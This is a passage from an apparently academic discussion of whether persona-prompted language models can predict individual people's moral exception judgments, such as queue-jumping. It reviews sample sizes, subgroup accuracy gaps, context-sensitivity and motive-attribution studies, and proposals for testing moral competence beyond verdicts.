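$\rho$ measures how strongly the model's errors cluster in particular people. It is probably above zero, since a model that misestimates how lenient someone is will tend to be wrong about that person repeatedly. With 20 stories, about 120 people per group are enough if $\rho = 0.05$, and about 300 if $\rho = 0.2$. The result applies only to those 20 stories, and the gap could be different for other stories.

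The pool survey in MoralExceptQA had 14 stories per person. Even with $\rho = 0.05$, it would need almost 150 people in each group, and it had 149 in total. Larger samples also become too small when a researcher combines traits. The 1,052 participants in Park and colleagues' study included 53 Asian Americans, so splitting them by gender and into two age bands would leave about 13 people in each cell. Only 2.3% of the participants hadn't finished high school, compared with a target of 10.6%, so the study provides little evidence about this group.

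Testing many groups produces more false alarms. The mega-study's demographic questions have 61 possible answers in total. If a researcher tested each one at the 5% level, about three would look significant even if accuracy were equal for everyone. With a strict correction for just ten comparisons, the sample size needed to detect a 5-point gap rises from 1,250 to about 2,100 per group.

Most of the human data on exceptions also comes from one country. Every participant in MoralExceptQA lived in the United States. The stories about local customs had only 200 participants across five countries. Nobody yet knows whether a model predicts exception judgments as well in Kenya or India as in the United States, or whether the education gap is the same there.

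### Who is harmed, and whether naming groups helps

Unequal accuracy matters most when someone acts on the predictions. A hospital might use simulated patients, instead of asking real ones, to decide which reasons for skipping a queue the public would accept. If the model is wrong more often about patients with little education, the hospital's rule will fit their views less well than other people's.

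*Simulating Society Requires Simulating Thought* (2025) describes a related loss, using a hypothetical simulation of a town hall on flood insurance. AI agents representing groups such as rural residents and low-income renters all come to support a single subsidy plan, but real renters might know of a problem with the plan that no agent mentions. The paper calls this replacement of people's knowledge an epistemic harm. Accuracy scores would miss it because they only cover answers to the questions in the survey.

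One response is to tell the model which group each respondent belongs to. But the model might then predict a typical member of the group, or a caricature of one, and so do worst for people who are unlike the rest of their group. Park and colleagues tested whether simulated answers matched the real person or a prediction based only on age, gender, race, ideology and party. When the model had a short paragraph the person had written about themselves, its answers matched the demographic prediction 15.6 percentage points more often than they matched the person. When it had the interview and survey answers, its answers matched the person 3.6 points more often than they matched the demographic prediction.

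Leaving the group out of the prompt doesn't make a model neutral, since its default answers may already fit some groups better than others. A more promising approach is to describe respondents by their own past verdicts and use their group membership only when scoring the predictions. The researcher can then check for unequal accuracy without giving the model a label to rely on. This check is still needed because past verdicts and interviews may reveal a person's group, and in Park and colleagues' study, interviews widened the accuracy gap between racial groups.

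## Judging whether a persona match shows moral flexibility

If a persona prompt passes all of these checks, the result could show that the model has moral flexibility and can tell when a rule should give way, even in new cases. Whether it does depends on what the model had to know to pass them.

### What a model has to know to get a match

The argument in favour starts from the fact that people disagree about exceptions. A model can't predict individual verdicts just by knowing what most people think, so one that succeeds must know something more. To see what, split a verdict into three parts:

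$$y_{ij} = m_j + u_i + r_{ij}$$

Here $m_j$ is the average answer to case $j$ and $u_i$ is person $i$'s leniency. The remainder, $r_{ij}$, shows whether this person accepts this particular exception more readily than their leniency would suggest. A model can match the majority by predicting only $m_j$, but one that predicts $r_{ij}$ seems to capture what makes a case an exception for that person. It probably could not keep predicting $r_{ij}$ in new cases without picking out features such as need or harm.

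The argument against treating a match as evidence of moral flexibility is that most scores don't isolate $r_{ij}$. A model that has learned which groups are lenient can predict $u_i$, and that may be enough to beat the majority baseline on divided cases without using the reason for skipping the queue. Shortcuts can sometimes predict $r_{ij}$ too. A model that associates religious people with objecting to any misbehaviour in a church could correctly predict that a religious respondent will object to queue-jumping there, without taking into account whether the person skipping the queue was ill or just impatient.

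A poor match wouldn't settle the question either, because a model could be good at identifying when a rule should give way and still fail to predict a respondent's judgment from age and gender alone.

### Two respondents who are equally lenient

In an invented example, two people judge the same ten cases of someone skipping a queue. The first accepts it whenever the need is urgent. The second accepts it whenever it doesn't undermine the queue's purpose, as when someone at a deli only wants tap water and takes nobody's turn. A persona prompt is supposed to predict both people's judgments.

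| Kind of case | Cases | First respondent accepts | Second respondent accepts | Persona accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent need, purpose unharmed | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Urgent need, purpose harmed | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| No urgent need, purpose unharmed | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| No urgent need, purpose harmed | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All cases | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The persona answers yes five times, as both respondents do, so it matches their leniency exactly. But it gets only six of the first respondent's verdicts right and four of the second's, about as many as random guessing would.

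This is because the persona has neither respondent's sensitivity. The first respondent accepts none of the five cases without urgent need and all five with it, while the persona goes only from two to three. The second respondent goes from none to five when the purpose is unharmed, while the persona moves in the wrong direction, from three to two.

A persona that perfectly copies the wrong person can still score well on leniency. If a researcher used the second respondent's verdicts to predict the first's, the number of acceptances would be exactly right, but six of the ten verdicts would be wrong.

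### How people and models respond to added context

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* measured shifts like these, though without personas. Its dataset, Contextual MoralChoice, has 302 dilemmas in which one of two actions breaks a moral rule. In one, the only way to save some hostages is to kill the leader of the gang holding them. GPT-4o wrote up to three variations of each dilemma, keeping the two actions the same. One variation spells out the good consequences of breaking the rule, which here are fewer deaths and crimes. Another adds emotional detail, such as the hostages' screams. The third makes the hostages the reader's family.

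The study tested 22 models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and surveyed 132 people, mostly young Europeans, about 20 of the dilemmas. Participants said which action they would choose, so their answers are not quite judgments about exceptions. They were 12.2 percentage points more likely to say they would break the rule when doing so would help someone close to them. Emotional detail added 10.5 points and explicit consequences added 8.3. Most models showed the reverse pattern, responding most to consequences. For Qwen3-8B, which answered the larger set of dilemmas, consequences added 17.5 points and a close relationship added only 6.1.

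The order of the three shifts in the human data is uncertain because their confidence intervals overlap almost completely. The instructions also told participants to go with their gut feeling, which may have made them pay less attention to consequences.

In the study, models that agreed with people on the plain dilemmas didn't always change their answers in the same places as people did. GPT-4.1 agreed with people on 10 of the 20 plain dilemmas, but its shifts for consequences correlated slightly negatively with people's (−0.12). OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, agreed on only seven, yet its shifts correlated with people's at 0.52 for consequences and 0.61 for emotional detail.

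Models that agreed with people more on the plain dilemmas also tended to shift more like them, with some clear exceptions. Across the 22 models, the correlation between a model's agreement on the plain dilemmas and the average of its three correlations is about 0.6, so the paper goes too far in describing the two kinds of agreement as largely detached.

The human data are also limited. Each participant saw only one version of each dilemma, so about 33 people judged each version. The measured shift for a single dilemma therefore has a standard error of roughly 11 points, about as large as the average shift. Even a model that responded exactly as people do would correlate poorly with such noisy estimates. The results are a good reason to test sensitivity separately, but they don't rank models reliably.

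The survey found that participants differed in leniency. According to its regression, a typical participant would break the rule 61% of the time in the plain version of a typical dilemma, compared with about 73% for someone one standard deviation more lenient and about 47% for someone one standard deviation stricter. But the regression assumes that added context affects everyone equally, so the study can't show whether some people are moved by need and others by family ties. With only about five answers per person for each kind of variation, there was too little data to estimate such differences reliably.

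One of its observations concerns dilemmas that contain an explicit command, such as a military order to stand down while civilians are in danger. Added context changed people's judgments of these dilemmas a lot but barely changed the models'. If persona prompts don't fix this, a simulated respondent could be much too strict whenever someone in the story states the rule as an order.

### Similar verdicts with different motives

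A model can also match people's moral verdicts while attributing different motives to the characters, as in the whistleblowing study, *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*. The study had two samples, of 125 and 742 people. Each participant read one version of a story in which a doctor either keeps quiet about a colleague's fraud or reports it to the hospital's compliance department, a regulator or a newspaper. They then rated the doctor on 16 character traits and 12 statements about motives, using a six-point scale.

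The five models (DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-120b) each gave 200 sets of ratings per version for each sample. Their personas matched the overall make-up of each sample rather than particular participants, so the study doesn't test predictions about individuals.

The models' average moral character ratings for the four versions correlated with those of the smaller sample at 0.90 to 0.95. But a correlation over four averages can be high even when a model barely distinguishes between two of the versions. Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.92 although it rated the doctor who went to the newspaper almost the same as the one who kept quiet (4.08 and 4.09).

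The table shows how ratings in the smaller sample changed when the doctor reported the fraud in any way instead of keeping quiet:

| Rating | People | Lowest and highest of the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Good moral character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Acted from duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Wanted to help others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Acted from self-interest | −0.80 | −3.07 to −0.31 |
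| Wanted to harm a colleague | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

People thought better of the doctor who reported the fraud, but also suspected that doctor of more hostility. The models mostly did not reproduce that suspicion, and hostility had less weight in their judgments of the doctor's character. When people rated the doctor's hostility one point higher, they rated the doctor's character about 0.13 to 0.15 points lower, other motives being equal. For most of the models, the corresponding change was between −0.07 and +0.01.

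The difference in these associations was statistically significant for four of the five models. Some of it may arise because the models often gave the highest possible rating, and ratings that hardly vary can't be strongly related to anything. That wouldn't explain why every model rated the whistleblower as more helpful when people didn't.

These differences should matter once the story changes. If the doctor reported the fraud to get a rival sacked, people who care about hostility would probably think less of the doctor, while a model that gives hostility little weight might hardly change its judgment.

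### Testing more than verdicts

Some philosophers and AI researchers call this the gap between moral performance, which is giving appropriate answers, and moral competence, which is giving them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. Haas, Bridgers and colleagues, a group from Google DeepMind and several universities, argued in *Nature* in 2026 that existing tests can't establish competence. UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of one co-author's university, describes their reasons.

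A model may give a good answer by repeating its training text, which already includes the standard dilemmas and what experts wrote about them. One research group therefore wants to use questions that no model has been trained on, including one in which artificial insemination would make a father his own half-brother. Models' answers can also depend on the format. In one case, models gave opposite answers to the same questions when asked for a brief open reply instead of a multiple-choice answer.

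Moral decisions also involve many considerations. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong, but not when it keeps a surprise party secret, and the day of the week makes no difference. A competent model should change its judgment because of the party but not the weekday, so a test has to vary both kinds of detail. Finally, norms differ between cultures. The group doesn't think a better-designed test can solve this, and suggests an international effort to develop evaluations for particular cultures.

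Persona prompts help with the last problem because they specify whose judgment counts as correct. They probably make the problem of imitation worse, because online text is full of claims about what conservatives, students or religious people think, and a model can repeat these without considering the case.

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compares predicting moral verdicts with predicting answers to maths questions. Many people believe that division always makes a number smaller. A system that perfectly predicted their answers would repeat the mistake, so its accuracy wouldn't show that it was good at maths. The comparison applies even more directly to personas, because an accurate persona of a careless respondent has to reproduce that respondent's careless judgments.

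One paper proposes testing five skills: noticing the morally relevant features of a case, weighing them, explaining why they matter, reaching an overall judgment, and recognising what further information would help. It reports two experiments with six models from 2024 and early 2025. About 590 people in each experiment compared pairs of written answers and said which showed more of each skill.

On 12 published stories, no model did significantly worse than non-expert humans on any of the five skills, and GPT-4o did better than they did on four. In the second experiment, which used 12 unpublished stories that mixed relevant features with irrelevant details, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 were significantly worse than people at noticing the relevant features.

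The reversal is smaller than it sounds. The results imply that assessors would prefer Claude's answer to the human one on this skill about 53% of the time for the published stories and 41% for the new ones. The researchers had also chosen the best of several human answers for each story. Professional philosophers did no better than other people, which raises some doubt about whether the assessors were recognising skill. Still, the design requires people and models to find the features that matter. The stories in MoralExceptQA don't require this because they mention little else.

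Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* describes current models as probably better at moral reasoning than the median human. If so, persona predictions are harder to interpret, because a model that reasons better than a respondent has to set that reasoning aside to predict the respondent's verdict.

Few evaluations of models' moral competence test anything beyond verdicts. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, reviewed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that reported such evaluations. All but one asked for verdicts, and 52 scored them against a reference answer, often crowd workers' judgments. Only 13 tested whether a model could adopt a different moral outlook when asked, which is close to what a persona prompt requires. None checked whether the reasons a model gave had produced its verdict.

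Snoswell and colleagues argue that most difficult moral questions have no single correct answer to score against, because reasonable people disagree. They would instead judge whether a model is reasonable, meaning that its verdicts fall within an acceptable range, it has adequate reasons for them, it treats similar cases alike, and its mistakes are understandable. MINT Research Lab, which worked on both papers, now focuses on similar properties, such as whether a model identifies what matters and whether its judgments fit together.

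A prediction of a respondent's verdict can be checked against what the person said, even if the moral question has no correct answer. But people sometimes change their verdict when asked about the same case again. A model that reproduced these changes would simulate people faithfully but fail to treat identical cases alike.

### Whether models simulate human psychology

A broader objection is that language models don't simulate people at all, so a match on familiar cases gives no reason to expect one elsewhere. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* that a model trained on text can be expected to handle new text that resembles its training data, but that there is no reason to expect human-like answers when the words are similar and the meaning is different.

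The test used 30 short descriptions of behaviour from earlier studies, along with a second version of each that changed a few words. For example, "cut the beard off of a local elder to shame him" became "to shave him". The 374 American participants rated either the original or the reworded set from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and four models rated both.

| | Average change in a rating after rewording |
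|---|---|
| People | 2.20 |
| Centaur | 1.25 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.18 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.42 |

Centaur is a version of Llama that other researchers trained on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments. On the original descriptions, all four models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher. On the reworded ones, the correlations fell to between 0.46 and 0.64. For example, people rated a campaign to free wrongfully convicted prisoners at 2.6 and one to free rightfully convicted prisoners at −1.35, but GPT-4o mini rated both at about 3.8.

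This failure is worrying for exception judgments because a case where the rule should hold and one where it should give way often differ by only a word or two, such as "hungry" and "starving".

Schröder and colleagues describe some of the evidence against their position. In 2023, Dillion and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's ratings and people's across 464 moral scenarios. In a later study by the same group, people rated GPT-4o's moral reasoning slightly above that of an expert ethicist. But the later study measured how good the reasoning seemed to people, so it doesn't show that the model would answer as they do.

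The models in the rewording test are also old, and GPT-4o mini was small even when it was new. Llama's and Centaur's ratings changed more than half as much as people's did, so they didn't depend on surface similarity alone. Some reworded items may have confused people too. Participants still gave a positive average rating (1.76) to someone who "helped a man in a wheelchair into a busy intersection", perhaps because many misread "into" as "across".

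Schröder and colleagues also cite a proof by van Rooij and colleagues that no feasible procedure can learn, from observations alone, to respond as humans do to every possible input. The proof doesn't rule out predicting verdicts on queue-jumping, which is a much more limited task.

The most practical reply is that a prediction can be useful even if the process behind it is nothing like human thought. An insurer can predict who will have an accident without simulating their driving. Schröder and colleagues would answer that, without a shared process, researchers must check the model against people again in every new application. Some critics add that anyone who has collected human answers for this check could use those instead of the model's predictions. That works if the researcher needs answers only from the people and cases already surveyed, but a model checked on 200 respondents might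 save work if it then predicts the verdicts of 2,000 similar people on similar cases.

### Predicting exceptions and making good ones

Predicting whether someone will allow an exception is a different task from deciding well whether to allow it. When a model is given the persona of one of the ten people who turned down the diabetic customer, it succeeds if it says "no", even though a model that has to decide whether the customer may go first should probably say "yes".

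What makes an exception good depends on one's moral theory. In the resource-rational contractualism of Levine and colleagues, an exception is good if everyone affected would agree to it. To estimate this, an AI system could ask the people involved, simulate a negotiation between them, imagine everyone acting the same way, or apply an existing rule. It should choose the method $m$ that maximises

$$E\left[\prod_{i=1}^{N}\Delta u_i(x_m) - C(m,x_m)\right]$$

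Here $x_m$ is the arrangement that the method produces, the product is the benefit to the $N$ people affected, and $C$ is the cost of using the method. Suppose that applying the queue rule has an expected benefit of 10 and a cost of 1, and simulating a negotiation has an expected benefit of 11 and a cost of 4. The rule is better, with a net benefit of 9 compared with 7. If someone in the queue is about to collapse, simulating a negotiation might produce an arrangement worth 40. Its net benefit would then be 36, compared with 9 for the rule.

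The formula is only a sketch, and the choice of method can depend on the units. Halving the size of the unit used for every gain and cost would double the cost but, with two people, quadruple the benefit. Levine and colleagues present the formula as one possible way to make the idea precise, and accept that someone who prefers another ideal, such as maximising total well-being, might need different shortcuts.

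On this account, a good exception has to benefit the people waiting as well as the person in need. They lose a minute today, but any of them might be the one in need next time, so they could gain from letting urgent cases through. They would have no such reason to let the cashier's relatives go first. Yet the people in the Contextual MoralChoice survey were more willing to break rules for those close to them, and an accurate persona would have to reproduce that preference. The paper warns that making models respond to context as people do could build human biases into them.

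The two tasks overlap when a system simulates a negotiation, because it has to estimate what each person wants and would accept. Persona predictions could supply those estimates, but their errors would carry over into the simulation. If the simulated conservatives in the queue care far more about order than real ones do, the system may reject an exception that the real people would have welcomed.

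### A test that varies one feature at a time

To find out whether a persona tracks a respondent's reasons, a researcher can write pairs of stories that differ in a single feature. For example, a girl who wants to go to the front of the snack line might have missed breakfast in one version and just eaten in the other. Other pairs would change the delay, the harm to others, whether the breach defeats the rule's purpose, or whether the person is a friend. Some should change only a detail that ought not to matter, such as the weekday. Each respondent judges both versions, preferably in different sessions so that the comparison isn't obvious. The persona also judges them separately.

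For each feature, person $i$'s shift over $n$ pairs is

$$s_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(y_{ik}^{\text{with}} - y_{ik}^{\text{without}}\right)$$

where $y$ is 1 for "OK" and 0 for "not OK". The main result is the correlation, across respondents, between their shifts and those of their personas. A model that gives everyone the majority's answer has the same shift for everybody, so it gets no credit.

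Leniency can still affect $s_i$. Someone who accepts nearly everything has little room to accept more when the need is urgent, so a model given only each person's leniency will predict some of the differences in $s_i$. The researcher can account for this by estimating leniency and sensitivity together, or by comparing equally lenient people, like the two respondents who each accepted five breaches. The first respondent's persona should respond more to need than the second's, and less to purpose.

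The test needs many answers from each person. With 12 pairs per feature, the standard error of one person's shift can be as high as 20 percentage points. If people's true shifts also have a standard deviation of 20 points, even a persona that predicted those shifts perfectly would have a correlation of only about 0.7 with the measured ones. Two features would take 48 judgments per person, so it is better to test two or three features well than to spread the judgments over ten.

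The stories must also be new to the model and different from any whose verdicts appear in the prompt. The easier version uses new stories about a familiar rule. The harder one uses a rule that the prompt never mentions, ideally an invented one like the ban on cannonballing. If the prompt shows that a respondent lets people skip queues when they are in pain, the persona should predict how much a bee attack changes that person's verdict on cannonballing into the pool. If it predicts the queue verdicts correctly but not the pool verdicts, it probably captures what the respondent thinks about queues but not what they count as a reason to break a rule.
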